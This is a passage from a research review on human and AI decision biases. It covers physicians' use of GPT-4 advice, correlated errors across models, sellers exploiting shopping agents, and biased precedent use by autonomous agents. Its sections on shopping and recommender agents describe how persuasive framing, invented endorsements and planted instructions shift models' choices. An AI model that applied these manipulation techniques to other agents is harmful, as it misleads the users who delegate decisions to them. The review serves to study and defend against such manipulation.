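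Awareness alone is also weak protection. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training and still reasoned less accurately when given wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Beck and colleagues' results support the concern about context, because the extra work of making a correction came from how the task was organised, which the employer or hospital usually decides rather than the developer.

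The article comes closest to requiring independent review for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no such rule for hiring. Two people who check the same suggested match may still make the same mistake, unless each also compares the face with several others without knowing which one the system chose.

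## When a model's advice offsets human bias

A model's advice offsets a person's bias when the final judgment is less biased with the advice than without it. For example, clinicians often ignore how common a disease is when they interpret a test result. GPT-4 mostly avoided this error, so its advice could correct theirs. Most experiments measure accuracy rather than bias. People in these experiments usually do better with AI advice than without it, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. When thousands of people use the same model, its advice can help each of them and still leave them with the same error.

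### Conditions for offsetting

Whether advice offsets a bias depends on the size and direction of the model's errors, how independent they are of the user's errors, and how much weight the user gives the advice.

The investor in the earlier example overestimates a fund's return by 10 percentage points, and their final bias is a weighted average of their own bias and the model's. If the model's bias is smaller than 10 points in either direction, giving its advice any weight reduces the investor's bias. If the model underestimates the return by 40 points, giving its advice a weight of 0.2 cancels the bias exactly (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0), but any weight above 0.4 makes the investor more biased than they were without the advice.

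A model that adopts the user's view cannot correct it. The model's independence from the user also affects how much their random errors cancel when their estimates are averaged. If each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points and the correlation between their errors is r, the average has a typical error of 10 × √((1 + r)/2). That is about 7 points when the errors are uncorrelated and 9.5 when r is 0.8.

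The best weight for the model's advice depends on how accurate the model is relative to the person. If the person's typical error is 10 points, the model's is 5, and the errors are unrelated, the advice should get a weight of 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8. This gives a typical error of about 4.5 points. Equal weights give about 5.6, which is better than the person's 10 but worse than the model's 5.

### Biases as useful asymmetries

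Waters and Honenberger define bias as a broken symmetry and argue that some biases are worth keeping because they reflect a real difference in the world, reduce noise, or serve a preference such as correcting earlier unfairness. Correcting unfairness comes closest to offsetting human bias. For instance, a recruiter who is too impressed by famous employers might benefit from a model that gives their names too little weight.

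The review does not discuss people and models correcting each other, and its argument supports only a limited version of this idea. It describes cognitive biases as mostly bad and says that a bias helps only if it has the right type, direction and size. A model used by many people cannot meet that condition for all of them. Suppose a model underestimates returns by 6 points, and two investors each average its estimate with their own. An investor who initially overestimates returns by 10 points ends up 2 points too high, but one who initially underestimates them by 2 points ends up 4 points too low. With an unbiased model, the first investor would end up 5 points too high and the second 1 point too low.

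### Trials of physicians with GPT-4

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a 2024 trial as evidence that access to a model does not necessarily improve physicians' reasoning. In that trial, 50 physicians worked on up to six diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the unassisted group.

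If the assisted score were a weighted average of the other two, GPT-4's weight would be only 2/16, or about 0.13. That does not prove that the physicians distrusted good advice, because some may never have seen an answer as good as those the researchers got. The researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and about a third of the participants had never used generative AI.

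A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found a clear benefit for decisions about treatment and further tests. Among its 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on five cases and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Part of the gain may reflect thoroughness, because longer answers scored higher and the scoring did not penalise wrong answers. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points. Ratings of potential harm were similar in the two groups.

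Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians the cases from the 2024 trial and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. The clinicians pasted the whole case into the model, either at the start or after writing their own answers. The model gave its own assessment and, for clinicians who had answered first, compared it with theirs. Both groups did better than clinicians without the model.

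| Trial | Without model | With model | Model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 | 74% | 76% | About 90% | 13% |
| Treatment and tests | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between unassisted physicians and the model disappeared with assistance. These shares are rough, since each trial had only five or six cases. They suggest that physicians' use of advice depends on how they receive it, so little use of advice in one trial does not show that physicians will always resist it. Experience with generative AI may also explain some of the difference between trials, because only 8% of the clinicians in the follow-up were new to it.

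The follow-up also showed that a clinician's answers can influence a model's analysis even when the model is told to analyse the case before considering them. When the model was given those answers, its supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. Without them, its list included all three diagnoses that another clinician had given for the same case only 3% of the time. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a diagnosis first, but give the model only the facts of the case.

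### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

People benefit more from knowing when to trust advice than from giving all advice the same weight. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses after AI advice, but they sometimes abandoned correct ones.

The form of a model's advice may affect how well people judge it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases with images. Advice from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. When the leading diagnosis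 was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time if it came in a list and about 25% to 31% of the time in the other formats.

The format alone may not explain these differences. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 65% with lists, so radiologists shown different formats saw wrong advice on different cases. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared when the researchers compared only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format.

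People can also give advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with advice from an image-reading AI. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

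### The chatbot that left no detectable trace

Trials with written cases cannot show how physicians use advice about patients they are seeing. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients at two Chinese hospitals described their symptoms to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The specialist then read the chatbot's report, which suggested diagnoses and tests. In the trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists, the chatbot shortened consultations by 29%.

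A classifier could barely tell the specialists' notes on chatbot patients from their other notes. The researchers had planned this test in advance, and they consider the result compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions.

The result does not rule out anchoring, because the classifier looked for differences between whole groups of notes. If the report moved one patient's diagnosis from asthma to bronchitis and another's from bronchitis to asthma, the two groups of notes could look the same. The analysis also used only 876 notes, and many had blank fields. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to prevent copying, so the design partly explains the lack of copied text.

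The specialists' own opinions suggest that the chatbot's diagnoses had some influence. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. A more direct test would be to hide these diagnoses from a random half of the specialists and compare how often each half's own diagnoses matched the chatbot's. If the chatbot's diagnoses had no influence, they could not have offset the specialists' biases.

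### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

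The result depended on who was more accurate alone. When people were, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). The review gives two examples from one set of experiments:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, the users who most need the AI to correct them will often be the worst at recognising when it is right.

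Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used other kinds of AI, but results for generative AI are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the experiments varied widely. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

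Comparing the combination with the better of the two puts the combination at a slight disadvantage, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, and its score is likely to include some good luck. Neither review measured whether advice reduced a particular bias, such as anchoring. A combination could be more accurate overall even if the person and the model share a bias that affects only a few cases.

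### One decision and a thousand

Advice can improve each person's judgment while making the group's judgment worse. Suppose a share is worth $100, and 1,000 clients each ask a different human advisor to value it. Each advisor's estimate is typically off by $20, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low. The average of the 1,000 estimates is then typically off by $20/√1,000, or about $0.63.

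Now suppose all 1,000 clients use one model that values the share at $110. Its $10 error is half the advisors' typical error, so most clients get a better estimate than before. But the average estimate is $10 too high, because every client gets the same error. If the clients' trades set the price, the share could become overpriced. Even if each client averaged the model's estimate with their own, and their own errors were independent, the average would still be about $5 too high.

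A client who makes only one investment gains nothing when other people's errors cancel out. Shared errors matter most when decisions combine, as in a market, or when people rely on second opinions. They also concentrate harm. Suppose 1,000 physicians each see one patient with the same illness. If each physician has an independent 10% chance of missing it, about 100 patients go undiagnosed. If they all follow a model that has a 5% chance of missing the illness in every patient, the expected number is 50, but the actual number is either none or 1,000.

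*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier theoretical work showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation and still produce worse results for society than less precise, independent assessments. Human errors are not fully independent either, since many people are overoptimistic or anchor on the same number. The example therefore overstates how well real advisors' errors cancel.

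### Correlated errors between models

Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 350 models. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

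Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real resumes. Each of 20 simulated firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen applicants at random, the share would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

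*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of even a very large number of such models would reduce the typical error by only about 12% compared with a single model's.

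The 0.77 probably overstates how much bias the models share. If two models both give an event a 30% chance, their errors match whether or not it happens, even if 30% was the best possible forecast. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro did not detect the models' biases spreading to forecasters on the website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release, but the test could easily have missed a small effect, and these forecasters were unusually skilled.

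Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models can agree more than chance predicts simply because both find the same questions hard. Comparing the models with people on the same questions partly controls for this. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared five older models with physicians on 2,133 cases. The models' wrong diagnoses matched each other more often than they matched physicians' wrong diagnoses. When a model's list of five diagnoses omitted the right one, an individual physician gave it in 30% to 38% of cases.

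Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine the physicians' and models' lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources. Adding one physician improved the results of every model, including those more accurate than the average physician. Because the physicians never saw the models' answers, their errors stayed independent and they did not have to decide how much to trust the advice.

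Such gains may shrink as models improve. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with groups of mid-level and senior physicians on 40 cases. Before assistance, the model was right in 36 cases, and neither group had a majority of correct answers in any of the other four. With the model's help, the number of cases that only the model solved fell from 13 to 4, but the number that no one solved fell only from 4 to 3. In these cases, physicians could correct almost none of the model's errors, although the model corrected many of theirs.

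## Exploitation of model biases by sellers and other interested parties

People who write what a model reads can profit from its biases. In simulated shops, a truthful change to a product's title or a one-line claim sometimes shifted a model's choices by more than 20 percentage points, mostly when the products were otherwise similar. The evidence on shopping is fairly good, although it comes from experiments rather than real customers' purchases. There is less evidence on hiring, legal disputes and investment.

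### Adversarial framing

Adversarial framing is truthful or ordinary-looking content that someone uses because it shifts a model's choice. Suppose 90% of buyers keep a kettle and 10% return it. The seller tests both figures on a popular shopping model, finds that the 90% figure sells more kettles, and prints only that one. The figure is true, and a human shopper might find it useful.

A rule against adversarial framing would have to stop sellers from choosing true words for their effect, which is a large part of advertising. A filter that removed every sales figure and expert recommendation would also remove useful information. False claims and hidden instructions are easier to police. An inspector can disprove an invented clinical trial, and a filter can look for text telling the model to ignore all other products, because such text has no purpose for a human reader.

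Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, argue that platforms can detect and block attacks on a model, but that competition through marketing text is harder to stop because each brand's text may be legitimate. They place vague, unsourced phrases such as "clinically proven" in a grey area between real and invented endorsements.

### Position and product titles in ACES

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes et al., 2025) introduces ACES, a simulated shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made almost 4,000 choices. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels to estimate the effect of each.

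*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites ACES as finding that agents chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. ACES's estimates support that figure only for Claude Sonnet 4. Its coefficient for the top row is 1.224, so it would choose a product there 3.4 times (e^1.224) as often as an identical one below it, or 77% of the time (3.4/4.4). The same calculation gives 74% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among columns, GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two.

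The platform controls where products appear, but sellers often pay for better positions. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113%, compared with 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect, nor did giving them a plain text list instead of a page.

Another experiment tested changes to product titles, which sellers control. GPT-4.1 rewrote one product's title in each of eight categories. It received the product's features and the shop's sales figures, with instructions not to invent anything. The products with rewritten titles gained an average of 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Only a quarter of the individual changes in market share were statistically significant, but some were large. A desk mat gained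 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after a rewrite that mostly shortened and reordered its title. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A seller therefore needs to know which model its customers use, and that knowledge can go out of date. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top.

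When sellers let a model write their product descriptions, the descriptions may also drift from truthful framing into false claims. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market for software tools in which seller agents were told only to compete. With every seller model tested, the descriptions came to overstate what the tools could do. With one model, the claims became so inflated that buyer agents chose tools by their position in the list.

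### Ratings, prices and one-line claims in ABxLab

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma et al., 2025) introduced ABxLab, software that changes a web page before an agent sees it. Agents built on 17 models chose between two similar products in an online shop. In some trials, the page included an extra line about one product, such as a claim that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Thirty people were given the same choices and made 1,500 decisions in total.

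The table shows how many percentage points the extra line added to a product's chance of being chosen, averaged over ten different lines.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Their figures only partly support this conclusion for the extra lines. In ordinary pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to these lines than people did. The largest effects came from pairs with equal ratings and prices, which the human participants did not see.

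Many of the responses were also reasonable. A higher rating made GPT-5 62 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people, but a shopper with no other information has good reason to prefer the better-rated product. Some of the extra lines contained useful facts, such as free shipping or a free second item. The Wirecutter line, which had the largest effect, would be good evidence if true, but the concern is that an agent gives such a line great weight without checking it.

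Stated preferences sharply changed how the agents responded to claims of expert approval. These claims had almost no effect when the agents were told that the user did not trust experts. When told that the user valued experts, the agents followed the claims almost every time and largely disregarded price and rating. A shopper who mentions one preference could therefore make the agent easy for sellers to manipulate.

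*Bias Beware*, an earlier study by Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), tested persuasive descriptions of products such as coffee machines, cameras and books. According to Chu and Hou, it compared price promotions, scarcity claims and endorsements by authorities, and the endorsements shifted recommendations most. That agrees with the result for the Wirecutter line.

### The price of a cue

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured the effect of a sentence as a price difference, because a choice rate does not show how much money a biased choice costs. They had a model choose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, one of which had an added sentence. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They call the price difference at that point the sentence's price-equivalent.

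For GPT-4o, the claim that a product was the best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, offset a price increase of 12.9% (95% confidence interval 10.9% to 17.1%). Suppose two pairs of headphones cost $130 each, and the seller of one adds this claim and raises the price by 12.9%, to $146.77. If 1,000 shoppers delegate the purchase to GPT-4o, about 500 get the more expensive pair and pay $16.77 more than necessary. Their total loss is about $8,400, or an average of $8.40 across all 1,000 shoppers. With a smaller increase, the seller would earn less per sale but win more than half of the sales.

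Some of that spending may be justified, since popularity is weak evidence of quality. In the audit's clearest case of adversarial framing, two products had the same return rate, but one description said that nine out of ten buyers keep the product and the other said that one in ten returns it. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for the first, or $29 on a $130 item. A seller who picks the wording for its effect is like the competing speakers in Leong's experiment, so the choice of wording should have little influence on what the model would pay.

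| Model | Best-seller claim | Expert recommendation | "Keep" instead of "return" | Low stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 0% or less |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.3% |

Ranking the effects by the price increase needed to cancel them can reverse a ranking based on choice rates. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with low stock 95% of the time and the one with the "keep" wording 72% of the time. But a 1.6% price increase was enough to cancel the effect of low stock.

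A sentence's price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as the sentence's influence, so a low value does not always mean that the sentence has little influence. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet usually chose the product with the expert recommendation, but a small increase in that product's price was enough to change its choice. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product with the best-seller claim at more than twice the price. This reflects its low sensitivity to price more than the influence of the claim, since it chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%.

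The dollar amounts are also specific to the test. Buecheler and colleagues used six pairs of headphones for these figures, and the best-seller claim's price-equivalent for GPT-4o ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. The products differed in almost nothing but price and the added sentence, which probably made the models more sensitive to price. Being listed first had a price-equivalent of at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, compared with 113% for Claude Sonnet 4's top row in ACES, where products also differed in brand and rating. In a real shop, the hidden cost of a sentence could be much more or less than $17.

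### Prestigious affiliations in paper review

The experiments so far mostly compared products with no clear right answer. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether a cue could make a model reject the best option. The researchers wrote 200 cases each for paper review, shopping and hiring. In each case, one option was slightly better than the others, and they added a cue to one of the weaker ones.

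In paper review, the cue was an affiliation such as Google DeepMind or MIT. With this cue, Gemini 3 Pro picked the best paper 57% of the time, down from 95%. The rate fell from 92.5% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 85% to 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 94% to 84% for GPT-4o. Reviewers' scores had already established which paper was better, so the affiliation should not have changed the choice. A weaker paper from a famous laboratory could therefore displace a better one from elsewhere without the laboratory saying anything untrue.

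Many of the study's other cues were invented claims or planted instructions, which fall outside adversarial framing, but they show that a model can resist an obvious attack and still follow an ordinary-looking sentence. In the shopping cases, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 92.5% to 97% when it was given an instruction to buy the weaker product, whereas a claim of high sales lowered its accuracy from 84% to 55.5%. In paper review, however, planted instructions lowered the same model's accuracy by 14 points.

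The effects depended on the options being close, so interested parties gain most when their option is already near the top. In the hiring cases where the best candidate met three criteria and the others met two, adding an endorsement to a weaker candidate lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When the others met only one criterion, its accuracy stayed at about 99%.

A warning in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 10 points to 3.5 for prestigious affiliations, and from 19.5 points to 8.5 for claims of high sales.

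### Known brands and their challengers

Models may recommend a well-known brand even without persuasive text. In a June 2026 study, Chu and Hou had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash choose from ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When the descriptions were otherwise identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

Preferring a known brand is not clearly an error, since a known brand has a track record. The preference was also weak on average. The models chose an invented brand over the real one half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. Claude Sonnet had a stronger preference, choosing the invented brand only 22% of the time even when its rating was 0.1 stars higher.

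Claims of clinical evidence worked about as well as better ratings, raising the invented brands' success rate from about 4% to 73%. Scarcity claims raised it to only 12%. Chu and Hou estimate that the clinical claims had the same effect as an extra 0.17 rating stars or a 15% discount. The evidence was fabricated, so these figures show the effect of unchecked false claims. Truthful text might have less effect, because few new brands have a clinical trial to cite.

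The advantage shrank as more brands used the same kind of claim:

| Invented brands making the claim | Recommendations for the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 100% |
| 1 of 9 | 19.8% |
| 3 of 9 | 55.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 75.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 93.8% |

Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. They note that invented brands without the claim received no recommendations once a competitor used it, but those brands had received none before either, so they lost nothing by not using it. When all nine invented brands used the claim, each received about 0.7% of recommendations, up from zero. They would be worse off only if writing the text cost more than that gain was worth. The clearest loser was the real brand when only one invented brand made the claim.

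### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers control their descriptions and platforms control the ranking. In a simulation published in January 2026, Affonso studied what happens when both learn to exploit the same agent. "Vertical tacit collusion" is when parties at different levels of a market harm customers together without communicating.

The simulated market has one platform, six sellers and an agent that follows a fixed formula instead of a real language model. The agent scores each product as

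score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

and is more likely to choose products with higher scores. The bias term rewards a high position, a badge, persuasive text and the presence of a decoy. Sellers decide how much to pay for position and how aggressively to write. The platform decides how far payments affect the ranking, and earns money from the winning seller's payment. Each repeats whatever has been profitable.

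The platform learns that ranking by payment brings in more money. Weaker sellers can then buy the top places, where persuasive text also works best. Shoppers' surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, changes as follows:

| Who learns | Change in shoppers' surplus |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two effects added up, the loss would be 17.4%. It is more than twice that because the platform changes who benefits from persuasive text. When the platform ranks sellers by quality, the best ones hold the top places and their persuasive text steers the agent towards good products, but when it ranks them by payment, persuasive text helps whoever has paid.

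Each party gains from its own step, given what the others do, so the parties don't need an agreement. Competition law mostly relies on evidence of coordination, and there would be none here. But Affonso reports that while the platform makes a modest gain, sellers' profits fall because they pay for positions and text that their rivals also buy.

The loss depends heavily on the agent's biases. When the agent considered only quality and price, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%.

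The simulated agent also gives quality very little weight. In the formula, quality and price together contribute −0.012 to the best product's score and −0.066 to the worst product's, so without bias the agent would choose the best product only 1.06 times as often as the worst. First place adds 1.30 to a product's score, which makes it 3.7 times as likely to be chosen as an identical product in fourth place. In ACES, by contrast, a quarter of a star in rating was enough to offset the top row's advantage for Claude Sonnet 4, and an eighth of a star for GPT-4.1. Tripling the weight on quality in the simulation reduced the extra harm to 10.6 points, but even then the quality gap between the best and worst products could not outweigh a place in the top three.

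The simulation also favours exploitation by assuming that prices follow a fixed formula, so sellers cannot win customers by charging less, and that shoppers never leave a platform that serves them badly. A real platform that depends on repeat customers has a reason to rank by quality. The simulation therefore gives a plausible mechanism, but its 37% figure is not a forecast.

### Applicants, litigants and fund promoters

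Job applicants have an obvious motive to exploit model biases, and the most direct evidence concerns them. Besides the prestige and decoy effects described earlier, Tang and colleagues found that adding a chief executive's recommendation to a weaker candidate's resume lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 41.5%. Claims of a competing job offer misled none of the four main models. The recommendations were invented, but a model that reads only the resume cannot tell them from real ones. A real recommendation is some evidence of ability, so an employer would want the model to give it some weight. An applicant usually doesn't know which model the employer uses, but wording that works on one popular model could work with many employers.

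Litigants could exploit a model's biases through the sum they claim, the order of their evidence and the way they describe a settlement offer. The legal experiments described earlier show that some such details can shift a model's judgment, but they did not test text that a party had optimised for that purpose. In litigation, unlike in shopping, the opposing party reads the same file and can argue the other side. This safeguard protects a court more than it protects a client who pastes only the opponent's offer into a chatbot.

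Fund promoters can choose which period of returns to show and whether to show prices or returns, so they can exploit the effects of chart type and wording described earlier. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* that models systematically preferred certain products, such as Apple and Microsoft shares, even after attempts to remove the bias. This is evidence of the models' existing preferences, but not of promoters' influence. To test that influence directly, researchers could give a model two funds with the same holdings, fees and record, have a promoter rewrite one description truthfully, and measure how much more in fees the model would accept for that fund.

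## Biases in agents that act without review

When a model acts without review, nobody reverses the decisions that a bias changes. If the agent consults its own past decisions, the bias can spread to new cases. In experiments, the recorded outcomes of three past cases shifted close decisions by tens of percentage points, and a wrong early lead kept some agents from finding the right answer. But agents avoided some human errors, and companies can test them in ways that don't work with people.

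### A 3-point shift in 100,000 decisions

Suppose a model decides 100,000 refund claims a year, and an irrelevant detail in the standard form raises approvals from 60% to 63%. If no one reviews its decisions, the model approves 3,000 claims that it would otherwise have denied. If staff review the decisions and reverse a third of these extra approvals, 2,000 remain. At $200 per claim, the bias costs $600,000 without review and $400,000 with it, plus staff costs.

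The 3,000 is a net figure. If it came from 5,000 new approvals and 2,000 new denials, about 4,670 claimants would still get a different answer after the review.

### Past decisions as input

Some systems look up similar past cases and add them to the prompt, which can help an agent decide consistently. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the outcomes and facts of those cases affect new decisions. The test used 65 requests under paraphrased public policies, such as the refund rules of the game shop Steam. All were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some of four tries and denied in others.

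The researchers showed each request with three near-copies that differed in a few details. The details supported approval in one set and denial in the other. They then recorded all three cases as approved, recorded all three as denied, or left out the outcomes. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

| Recorded outcome of past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
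|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Not shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from denied to approved raised approvals by an average of 41.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.3 to 52.0). In one example, a customer requested a refund for a game after playing it for three hours, one hour over the limit for an automatic refund. DeepSeek never approved the request in six tries when the past cases were recorded as denied, and always approved it when the same cases were recorded as approved.

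The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. For example, a request involving three hours of play may look worse next to cases that stayed under the limit. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3). It therefore moved decisions on the first group away from the human answer, even though comparing cases this way could be a reasonable inference.

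Even an accurate record of past cases can distort decisions. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests without past cases, 44.1% after three correct approvals, and 28.7% after three correct denials.

An agent that learns from its own record can also amplify a bias. If each extra percentage point of approvals among the retrieved cases adds 0.4 points to new approvals, roughly in line with the 41.7-point effect, a 3-point bias adds 1.2 points in the next round and 0.48 in the one after. The total approaches 3/(1 − 0.4), or 5 points, which is 5,000 changed decisions per 100,000 instead of 3,000. If staff reverse a third of the changed decisions before they enter the record, about 2,700 remain. The reduction is nearly half because the review also keeps the reversed decisions from influencing later cases.

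This calculation is close to a worst case, since it assumes that every request is borderline and has near-copies on file. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes moved approvals by only 9 points. At that rate, a 3-point bias would grow to 3.3 points.

Yao and colleagues also tested a remedy for wrong records, in which a model decides each retrieved case again from its facts before the agent sees it. When a quarter of the recorded outcomes were wrong at random, decisions shifted about 18 points toward the errors. Deciding the cases again cut this shift to 6 points or less. But the checking model also made errors, and on a measure that included them, the improvement was only 31% to 50%, short of the researchers' 70% target.

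### Early leads in a search

An agent that searches for evidence chooses what to read, so an early mistake can affect which facts it sees. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional people and events. The first page of search results always included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer.

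When agents had to search for evidence, listing the wrong document first made nine of ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unreliable. When the prompt supplied all the evidence, order had a detectable effect in only one model. This difference may not be due to searching alone, because the searching agents could make only three tool calls and might not have read everything.

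For Claude Opus 5, the effect seems to come from which documents the agent read. When the wrong document was listed first, the agent gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it opened the right document, but in 43% of the runs in which it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document.

A wrong suggestion can also misdirect an agent's search. When a user proposed a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it, accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models. Accuracy did not fall detectably in the other three, Claude Opus 5 and two other Claude models. GPT-5.6 Luna became 55.5 points less likely to retrieve any evidence against the suggestion.

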